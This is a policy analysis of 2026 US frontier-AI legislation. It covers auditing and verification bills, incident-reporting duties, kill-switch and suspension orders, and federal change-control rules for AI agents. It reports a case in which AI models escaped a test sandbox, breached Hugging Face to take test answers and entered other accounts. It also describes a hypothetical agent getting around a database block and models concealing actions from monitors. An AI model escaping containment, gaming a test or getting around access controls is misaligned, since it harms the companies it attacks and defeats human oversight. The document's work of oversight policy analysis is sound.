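Auditing a company against its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. "We will consider additional safeguards" is much easier to comply with than a 20% limit. The audit would still be useful because it would at least settle whether a developer's staff follow its framework, which outsiders can't currently tell from reading it.

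### Judging whether the risk is acceptable

An IVO would assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

In its simplest form, the test is whether B > p × L, where B is the expected yearly benefit, p is the yearly probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss if one happens. The bill doesn't prescribe this formula, but it is a natural way to apply the definition. For example, a hypothetical model with $20 billion in yearly benefits and a 1% yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster would pass easily, because its expected loss is $5 billion a year. A model with the same risk but only $4 billion in yearly benefits would fail.

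The standard therefore allows more danger from a more valuable model, whether or not the people exposed to the danger share in the benefits. Its defenders can fairly reply that society already weighs benefits against harms for medicines and cars, and that a fixed limit on risk would also require someone to estimate p. But regulators have trial results and accident statistics for those products. Nobody can currently measure whether a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1% or 5%, and that difference decides whether the model passes in this example. In practice, an IVO would probably judge the quality of the safeguards and treat the numbers as rough estimates. Much would then depend on the minimum requirements for assessments, which the bill leaves to the Under Secretary.

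The assessment would run in a cycle:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over the wording before the government sees it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
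4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

An IVO can't block a model. The text requires the developer to respond to the IVO's recommendations but doesn't directly require it to adopt them, although the Under Secretary could specify by rule when corrective action is mandatory. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

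A developer that breaks the rules on frameworks, audits or IVOs would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. One continuing violation could cost up to $365 million a year. That is more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company just above the top tier's threshold, at about $1.7 billion, but less than 1% for a company with revenue of $50 billion, which might find paying the penalty cheaper than delaying a product. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which a company would find harder to treat as a business cost.

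### Rival proposals in Congress

The July bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to the think tank FAI, the draft drew heavy criticism for displacing state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, calls the July bill the first federal blueprint for independent verification, so the June draft presumably had no comparable system of licensed verifiers.

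Two more proposals appeared on 19 November. Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to her announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy, the Republican among the three, says it would bring in outsiders to check the companies' work. The three sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December.

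In September, Senator Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could require every AI company to have independent monitors inside it, an idea he called one of the most promising suggestions. He introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three current proposals and judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. On auditing, the proposals differ mainly in who examines the models and against what criteria.

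| Proposal | Who examines | Against what | Control over release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A hired auditor, plus an IVO for very large developers | The developer's own framework; for the IVO, whether benefits outweigh risk | Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | No binding federal safety standards | Government could block dangerous models | Trahan's proposal; Obernolte has not formally joined it |
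| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards that the government sets | Commerce could block release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Conditions for a licence | No release without approval | Newly introduced in the Senate |

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. CAISI, the federal centre also working on agent standards, could limit how fast developers' models grow in capability and require developers to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Most of this would start only 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the proposal's biggest problem.

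None of these proposals is binding yet, and their sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress. But the drafts show the debate moving away from displacing state laws. The leading House draft in June would have displaced them for three years, while none of the three proposals current in December would displace stronger state laws.

### The White House's voluntary auditors

The first outside auditors under a federal arrangement may start work without a statute. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a task force on AI adopted a charter in October. The task force has since agreed dates with the six companies.

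Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

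The December deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the standards are due. That may help if the companies let the auditors comment on drafts, but nobody has yet told the auditors what counts as passing. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review that it never publishes.

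The accord might still get six of the most important developers to find an auditor and negotiate access by the new year, which no bill could do in that time. Outsiders should look for three documents from each developer: the scope of the engagement, the standard the auditor applied, and at least a summary of the findings.

### Can the auditors be independent?

Under the July bill, the developer chooses and pays the IVO. Credit-rating agencies worked on similar terms before 2008, and the ratings that issuers of mortgage securities paid for turned out to be far too generous. An IVO with one or two very large clients would have an obvious incentive to keep them.

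To address this, the bill requires licence applicants to demonstrate independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. These are good rules, but revocation depends on someone discovering the failure. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could keep its clients happy for years before anything exposed it. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, and frequent use of that power would probably discourage leniency more than the threat of revocation.

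Fathom supports a competitive marketplace of IVOs. Competition should improve methods and lower prices, but it can also let developers choose the most lenient IVO. If the Under Secretary assigned each developer an IVO and set the fee, developers would lose that choice and IVOs could still compete for licences, but the July text does not provide for this.

The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury resulting from willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A utility that lost $2 billion of equipment could not sue the IVO, even for willful misconduct. Some protection is probably necessary, because few insurers would cover a small audit firm against losses that large. But immunity for ordinary negligence removes one of the main reasons for an auditor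 to be careful.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI, a group that advocates for AI regulation, objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is a serious omission because even an honest auditor needs to know what to ask for. An auditor can demand every test record, but only staff would know if managers cancelled a worrying test before anyone wrote it up.

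Developers also try to shape the rules auditors will judge them by. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The episode is a good reason for a regulator not to let developers write the audit standard, though they are entitled to propose legislation and know the technology better than most legislators do.

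### Are there enough auditors?

A capable auditor needs people who know how to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and many of those people work for the developers. Independence rules reduce the supply further, since they may exclude people who recently left a developer or still hold its shares. The July bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists as long as the IVO remains fully responsible, which would help with narrow subjects such as biological weapons.

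A very large developer would have to retain an IVO only from one year after the government first licensed one with capacity to take on the work. This delay evidently allows for a shortage of IVOs. If Congress passed the same text in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due around the end of August. If the government then licensed the first such IVO at the start of 2028, very large developers would have to retain one from the start of 2029. If no qualified body applied, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the size and independence of the market.

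Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not depend on the developer for fees. But the government would have to hire from the same small group of experts, usually at lower pay. Its record with easier reviews isn't encouraging. For example, NASA had not finished reviewing its one high-impact AI use.

In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, called the July bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted its sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions. Clearer provisions would also ease the shortage, because auditors who know exactly what to examine need less time and fewer senior staff.

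Independence looks easier to fix than the shortage of experienced evaluators, because Congress could mostly fix it by changing who selects and pays the IVO. Legislation can't create experienced evaluators, so an early audit requirement may produce shallow audits. A sensible compromise would be to start with the few largest developers, as the top tier roughly does, and add others as the profession grows.

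### What a company that only uses the model gets

A water company that buys access to a frontier model and builds an agent to edit its firewall rules would not need a framework, an auditor or an IVO under the state laws or the July bill. Neither would a vendor that built the agent on someone else's model.

A company that modifies a model needs to be more careful, because the July text counts the original training run and later fine-tuning together towards the 10^26 operations. If the water company downloads an openly available frontier model and trains it further on its own network records, someone could argue that it has become a frontier developer. It probably has not, since it did not carry out the original training, but the text doesn't settle the point. Even if it did count as a frontier developer, it would owe no transparency report if it kept the modified model to itself, because the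 bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. It would still have to report serious safety incidents.

The SAFE AI Act could affect users indirectly, because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the water company's agent damaged a neighbouring utility's network, the neighbour might be able to claim from the model's developer. It is less clear whether the water company could claim for damage to its own systems, because it is a customer rather than a third party.

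For now, the main benefit to users is documents. Large developers already have to publish their frameworks and model reports in California, and the FRONTIER Act would add audit and IVO summaries. The water company could use them in its own assessment:

| Document | What the company can learn | What it still has to establish itself |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Which dangers the developer tests for, and when it adds safeguards | Whether those tests resemble the company's network |
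| Transparency report | Intended uses, restrictions and the results of risk assessments | Whether the agent's task falls within the intended uses |
| Compliance audit summary | Whether the developer followed its framework | Whether the framework deals with mistakes in routine changes |
| IVO report summary | Whether an outsider found the catastrophic risk acceptable | What the agent could damage with the credential it holds |

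The transparency report is likely to be the most useful. If a developer advises against unsupervised use on safety-critical systems, a company that ignores this advice will struggle to explain its decision after an accident. But the report may not describe the model version the company is using, because a developer only has to publish a new report for a new or substantially modified model.

An IVO summary can also go out of date without the user knowing. If an IVO concludes an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it has seven days to tell the developer and the Under Secretary. The July text requires the developer to publish the regular reports but not these supplemental ones. The water company could therefore rely on a withdrawn finding for up to six months, until the next regular report. If the bill or something like it passes, companies that run infrastructure on frontier models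 should ask for a contract term requiring the developer to tell them promptly when an auditor or IVO withdraws a finding about a model they use.

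## Reporting incidents and being able to stop a model

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

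OpenAI turned off some of its models' usual safeguards to test how well the models could attack computer systems (OpenAI, 2026). The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, escaped an isolated test environment and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face held the test answers and took them from its live database. They also got into accounts at four other services. OpenAI concluded that the models were only trying to pass the test. It has since deactivated the prototype and brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the models did.

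Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes test runs in which agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. If a rule had required OpenAI to report its early warnings, an outsider might have asked how well the test environment was isolated, and done so before the models reached another company.

### Who must report, and how fast

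California and New York have enacted reporting duties for frontier developers. Three federal bills would add others, but none has become law.

| Instrument | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
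| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers the act covers | Safety incidents as the act defines them | State Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, most of which need no harm; the November revision adds near misses and incidents affecting critical infrastructure | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours after the facts support a reasonable belief; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
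| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Developers that Commerce designates | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities, theft of model weights, near misses | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days after the developer knows or reasonably believes it happened; sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies with at least $500 million in revenue from the technology | "Covered incidents", including loss of control | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | 15 days after becoming aware |

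Illinois's SB 315 also provides for incident reporting, and a developer should take its deadline from the statute itself.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. In California, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach on that ground. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four triggers don't require harm, and reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. That reading is reasonable, but the bill doesn't define the phrase, and a developer whose model made a minor escape would have good reason to read it more narrowly.

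The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors cite the Hugging Face breach as a reason to pass it, but that breach began in a structured test. DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models left the test environment, because the bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue that the breach still falls under "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why it doesn't clearly address a breach that begins in a test.

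The AI Incident Reporting Act deals with tests more carefully. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June and is the only sponsor listed in LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a developer needn't report a model's attempt to evade oversight or gain unauthorized access if an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour was its only cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in production. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit attacks on test targets, but the models attacked a real company, so the exception would be hard to claim.

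This bill also covers near misses, but only where luck or an outsider prevented the harm. If an agent was about to disable a power company's control network and failed only because an engineer there happened to have taken a server offline for maintenance, the model's developer would have to report it. If the developer's own monitoring had stopped the agent, the near-miss clause wouldn't apply, though the attempt might still be reportable as unauthorized access. Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

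In exchange, developers would get unusually strong protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. Federal agencies could still use it to respond to a danger, and a plaintiff who learned the same facts elsewhere could still sue. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), Moran describes the bill as an early-warning mechanism. The protection suits that purpose, since a company that expects its report to be used in court will write as little as it can. But the ban on regulatory use seems too broad, because a state that learned from a report that a developer's safeguards were failing could not use it to make the developer improve them.

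### The ability to stop a model

*Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* reports that many technology companies have agreed to let the government preview their models, but that nothing requires them to keep a way to shut the models off. Representatives Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July to require one, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

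Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company is covered if it meets three conditions:

- it runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at the market price of cloud computing, or a product that incorporates such a system;
- it offers the technology to others through a hosted service or programming interface;
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

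A company that sells an agent built on someone else's model could therefore be covered if it is big enough, but a hospital that only uses the agent is not. Which models meet the $100 million threshold also depends on the price of computing. If cloud computing became half as expensive, a model that needs $150 million of computing today would cost $75 million and no longer qualify, even though it would be just as capable. DHS would update the definitions every year and could correct for this.

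DHS, acting through CISA, would have 90 days to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use that looks risky, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, DHS would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

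For companies that run infrastructure, the power to suspend one account is probably the most useful of the four. If an attacker hijacks a single agent, the model's provider can block that agent without shutting down a hospital's agent that runs on the same model. The bill is much weaker against models that anyone can download, because a developer can shut down the copies on its own servers but not those on other people's.

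A company that breaks these rules would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. Minor violations and technical defects that it corrects within 30 days of discovery would be exempt.

### Emergency orders

Both the Kill Switch Act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the government order a company to restrict or suspend a model, but the grounds and limits are quite different.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
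|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | DHS, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce |
| Ground | A covered incident has occurred | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| How long it lasts | No expiry date | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, which Commerce can renew |
| First review | The company petitions DHS within 48 hours; DHS has five days to decide, and silence counts as refusal | The company applies for a hearing within 10 days; Commerce has 30 days to decide |
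| Court | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days of the order | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order |
| Maximum civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, plus prison for individuals who wilfully violate an order |

Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on 1 March. Commerce needs only a preliminary determination of risk, and it can skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent. The developer has until 11 March to apply for a hearing. If it applies on the last day, Commerce has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless Commerce replaces it with a final one, which requires a written finding with reasons. A final order issued on 14 April would run until 13 July, and Commerce could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that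 time.

Until there is a final order, the developer can bring only constitutional claims in court. A mistaken provisional order could keep a model offline for about six weeks, and if Commerce let the order lapse, no court would review it on non-constitutional grounds. Once a final order exists, the court can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but filing suit doesn't pause the order. The House text does bar Commerce from issuing the same provisional order twice on the same facts.

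### Should the government have this power?

One objection is that officials will react to false alarms. Under the Kill Switch Act, a model's concealment of an action from a monitoring system is a covered incident even if no harm follows, and a broken log can look like concealment. A mistaken report wastes some staff time, but a mistaken shutdown could do far more harm to the company and its customers. The bill's supporters can answer that an order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a puzzling log should lead to a slower service or a blocked account rather than a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act has a much higher threshold, allowing an order only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

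Customers have a stronger complaint. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) says the proposal raises concerns about continuity for businesses that depend on the models. The Kill Switch Act makes DHS consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the test for an individual order covers only the incident, so an official could meet it without considering how many hospitals use the model. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce limit an order to particular users or purposes, so Commerce could spare the hospitals, but it wouldn't have to. Both bills would be better if they required officials to consider customers before giving an order, at least when there is time.

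The third objection is that this gives too much power to one official. A government that can switch off a model can threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety. Foreign governments already worry about this. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch".

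The best reply is that the executive branch already restricts models under laws written for other purposes. Lieu cited the Commerce Department's use of export-control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A statute could instead state the grounds for restrictions, set deadlines and involve a judge. This is a good defence of the FRONTIER Act, which would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It is a weaker defence of the Kill Switch Act, which would leave the other powers in place and whose orders would never expire.

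Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the Kill Switch Act, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". But a driver controls a car's brakes, and here a third party could apply them. Much depends on whether that party is competent. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, expresses doubt that a new office in Commerce would improve on CAISI, which it describes as short of resources and talent. An office without technical staff would be more likely to miss a real emergency or order an unnecessary shutdown.

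### An agent deletes a hospital's database

Suppose a hospital uses an agent built on a frontier model to delete an old test database. The agent confuses the names of two databases and deletes the live patient database instead, using a valid credential. Staff work on paper for two days while engineers restore a backup. The hospital loses $4 million, but no patient is harmed.

In an otherwise identical case, the hospital has blocked the agent from the live database, and the agent gets around the block to finish its task.

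| Definition | Plain mistake | Agent gets around the block |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No: no death, injury or catastrophe | Probably not, for the same reason |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably not: the agent stayed within its permissions | Probably, as loss of control |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No: the agent didn't try to evade anything | Yes, if Commerce has designated the model |
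| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not: far below $100 million in damage | Probably, as a loss-of-control scenario |

The plain mistake falls outside both Acts, for different reasons. The Kill Switch Act covers unintended conduct, but only if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. If twenty-five hospitals each lost $4 million, the losses would total $100 million, but it isn't clear that DHS could add them together. The AI Incident Reporting Act has no such threshold for dangerous behaviour, but it covers behaviour that shows signs of a model resisting control, and an agent that confuses two names shows none. Commerce could add other kinds of incident by regulation, if they relate to serious harm to national security or public safety.

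The Kill Switch Act might still cover the mistake under its definition of loss of control, which applies to a model that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, "including" one that acts contrary to instructions in a high-stakes context. If the hospital had told the agent never to touch the live database, DHS could argue that the deletion qualifies. The developer would reply that the agent pursued the intended goal but did it badly. It might add that the hospital is a user rather than an "operator", a word the bill doesn't define. If an engineer had approved the deletion, as Grigorev did with his course platform, the argument for loss of control would be even weaker.

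The November revision of the FRONTIER Act might cover the hospital's outage, because hospitals are commonly treated as critical infrastructure. But even with a broad definition, all these reporting duties fall on developers or large providers, which may never learn of the outage because none of the duties requires the hospital to tell its supplier. The hospital may have to report the outage under separate rules for infrastructure operators. It should also tell the supplier, because other customers may be about to make the same mistake, and its contract should say whom to call.

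### When an order suspends the model

A company whose agent runs on a suspended model may get no warning, and the agent could stop halfway through a job. The Kill Switch Act requires the provider to notify users "to the extent practicable". The July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't require any notice to customers, and Commerce would publish final orders but not provisional ones.

Most of the preparation has to happen earlier. The inventory should show which systems depend on which model, so staff can find every affected agent within minutes. For each agent, somebody needs to know how to do its work by hand and have a credential that doesn't depend on it. A backup model helps only if the company has already tested it on the same tasks. It should come from a different developer, because a FRONTIER Act order would normally also cover modified versions of the suspended model and later models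 trained largely on its outputs.

On the day, the company should take these steps in roughly this order:

1. Revoke the agent's credentials. The order may mean that the model is dangerous, and even if it doesn't, an agent that comes back without warning could resume a task that staff have since finished or reversed.
2. Find any unfinished changes by comparing the last saved plan with the real systems, and either complete them by hand or undo them.
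3. Keep the logs, because investigators may want them and the company may need them for a claim against its supplier.
4. Ask the supplier for the order's exact scope. It may exempt some users or allow an earlier version.
5. Freeze changes that can wait, and give the urgent ones to a person.

Getting the same model through a reseller would be a bad idea, because a FRONTIER Act order also binds anyone who knows about it and helps the developer continue the suspended activity. A company running its own downloaded copy is probably outside that rule, but it should get legal advice and find out why the government acted before giving the copy access to a live system.

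Plugging in a replacement model with the old agent's permissions is a significant change to the system made in a hurry, and the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. It should start by proposing changes for a person to apply. The original model needs the same caution when it returns, since the developer may have altered it to comply with the order.

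## Changing critical infrastructure and regulated computer systems

Federal agencies, electric utilities and drug makers had to approve, test and record changes to their computer systems long before AI agents existed. Most of the rules that require this don't mention AI. Whether they apply depends on which system is changing, so they cover an agent's edit to a firewall as well as an engineer's. But their drafters assumed that one person would propose each change and another would have time to read it.

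No single rule on system changes covers all critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that private companies own much of it. Their duties depend on the sector. A large power plant must follow detailed, enforceable rules on configuration changes, while operators in some other sectors have little more than voluntary guidance.

### NIST's controls on changing a system

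NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls. Federal agencies must apply it to their information systems. Cloud providers that sell to agencies implement many of the same controls through FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. Other organisations can use the catalogue voluntarily, and some contracts require it.

FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* shows which classes of cloud service must meet each control. Of the three classes it covers, Class B has the fewest requirements and Class D the most. Numbers in brackets mark add-ons to a basic control.

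| Control | What it requires | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3, change control | Decide which types of change to control; review, approve or reject each one; keep records and monitor | C, D |
| CM-3(1) | Use automated tools that block a change until the approvals arrive | D |
| CM-3(2) | Test and document a change before finalising it | C, D |
| CM-4, impact analysis | Analyse effects on security and privacy before making the change | B, C, D |
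| CM-4(1) | Do that analysis in a separate test environment | D |
| CM-5, access restrictions | Define, approve and enforce limits on access for making changes | B, C, D |
| CM-5(1) | Enforce those limits automatically and record the enforcement | C, D |
| CM-5(4), dual authorization | Require two approvals to make specified changes | None |
| CM-5(5) | Limit privileges to change live systems, and review them periodically | C, D |

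If an agent at a Class C provider proposes to open a port so that a monitoring tool can reach a database, CM-4 requires the provider to work out beforehand what else could reach the database through that port. Under CM-3, the provider must review the proposal, approve or reject it, and keep a record. CM-5 limits which accounts can apply the change.

CM-3 applies only to the types of change that the provider has chosen to control. If the provider's list leaves out firewall rules, nobody has to approve the new port under CM-3, although CM-4 still requires the analysis. The provider also chooses how long to keep the records. An auditor should therefore check the list and the retention period before looking at any individual change.

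Only Class D services must have tools that block unapproved changes. At a Class C provider, an agent with a powerful credential could apply a change before anyone had approved it. The provider would have broken CM-3, but it might not find out until someone reviewed the records. Any provider can add a block voluntarily. It is probably the most useful control in the table for agents, because it doesn't depend on a person noticing the change in time.

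Another control, AC-6, requires least privilege for users and for "processes acting on behalf of users". NIST wrote that phrase with ordinary software in mind, but it also describes an agent well. Least privilege is easy to apply to a backup script, which only needs to read certain files and write to one place. It is much harder to apply to an agent whose task is to keep a website running, because almost any permission might help. An agency can make this workable by giving the agent narrower tasks, each with its own short-lived credential.

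The catalogue's AU family covers audit records. Under AU-3, a record must show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. AU-9 requires agencies to protect logs from unauthorised changes and deletion, so an agent that can edit its own log is a problem under existing rules. But AU-3 doesn't expressly require the model version, the saved plan or the name of the person who assigned the task. A record naming only the agent's service account might satisfy an assessor, even if twelve engineers can give that agent instructions. The proposed agent logs and NIST's draft overlays could fill this gap, but an agency can already add the missing fields itself.

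### How CM-4 differs from an AI impact assessment

An AI impact assessment examines how an AI system affects people, and usually covers many changes at once. A CM-4 analysis does not replace it, because CM-4 covers only how one change affects a system's security and privacy.

The two overlap on privacy. NIST's discussion of CM-4, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, includes new risks to individuals' privacy and effects on supply-chain partners. For CM-3, NIST advises that the senior privacy official should update the privacy impact assessment when a change affects privacy risk, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*. A privacy impact assessment also differs from an AI impact assessment, since it covers what an agency does with personal information.

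Suppose an AI agent at a benefits agency proposes that claimants enter a code from a text message when they log in. The CM-4 analysis would show that fewer criminals could take over accounts and that the agency would have to protect a new list of phone numbers. The change looks good on security grounds, but CM-4 doesn't require anyone to count the claimants who have no mobile phone and would lose access to their benefits.

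If the agent is a high-impact use under M-25-21, its impact assessment should consider that kind of harm. But the agency wrote the assessment before deploying the agent, perhaps months before anyone thought of text-message codes, so the agency could comply with both requirements and still lock people out. A simple remedy is to add a question to the change form about who outside the organisation could lose a service, and to send any change with a worrying answer to whoever maintains the impact assessment.

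### FedRAMP's move from permission to notice

FedRAMP used to expect cloud providers to request approval for significant changes, but it has now moved to notifications. *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, an earlier draft, justified this on the grounds that an authorization should already include the authority to make most changes in customers' interests without asking first.

The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), make a provider sort every potential significant change into a category.

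| Category | Examples | Notice to agency customers and others |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Updating firewall rules, adding capacity, routine patching, refreshing access tokens | None |
| Adaptive | An operating-system update with known breaking changes; adding a model to an approved AI service | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Moving large amounts of federal data between data centres; a new AI capability that affects federal customer data differently | Initial plans 30 business days before starting and final plans 10 before; again within 5 after finishing and within 5 after verification |
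| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to another class | Outside these rules; needs a new assessment |

An agent that edits firewall rules all day could fall entirely within FedRAMP's category of routine changes. FedRAMP notes that these changes are often fully automated and may happen without human intervention. To qualify, the activity must be regular, need no executive approval and have no major impact on availability. Replacing every physical firewall to fix a vulnerability would not qualify.

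The provider has to choose a change's category before it knows how the change will turn out. An agent's edit might look like hundreds of earlier ones and then cut an agency off from its own records. If the agent also chooses the category, it effectively decides whether customers hear about the change in advance. Providers must keep auditable records of how they categorized changes, and FedRAMP can request them. It would be safer for a person to write fixed rules for categorizing changes and for the agent to apply them, referring anything unusual to a person.

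A notice must include the impact analysis and the approver's name and title. An agent has no job title, so the provider will need to name a person. That identifies someone responsible, but a manager whose name is automatically added to every notice may not have read any of them.

Introducing an agent can be a significant change. If the agent will read customers' databases, the provider should probably treat its introduction as a transformative change and give 30 business days' notice. Introducing an agent that adjusts capacity using only usage figures might be an adaptive change. Adding a new model to an approved AI service later is also adaptive, as long as customer data doesn't go to a new service, so customers might not learn for up to two weeks that a different model has been making changes.

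In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change first and submit the paperwork later. This makes sense during an attack, but the provider's procedures should name who can declare an emergency. Otherwise, an agent that mistakes a traffic spike for an attack could use the exception to skip the notice period.

Notice after the fact is reasonable for security patches, since waiting for permission leaves a known vulnerability open. It is less suitable for adaptive changes, because an agency with an unusual setup may be the only party that could have predicted a problem. FedRAMP can use a corrective action plan to make a particular provider seek advance approval again, but normally only after something has gone wrong.

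The NIST controls apply even when no notice is required. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) stresses that the process still requires strict change management. A Class B provider must do the CM-4 analysis for a routine firewall edit, and a Class D provider must block controlled changes until an authorized person approves them.

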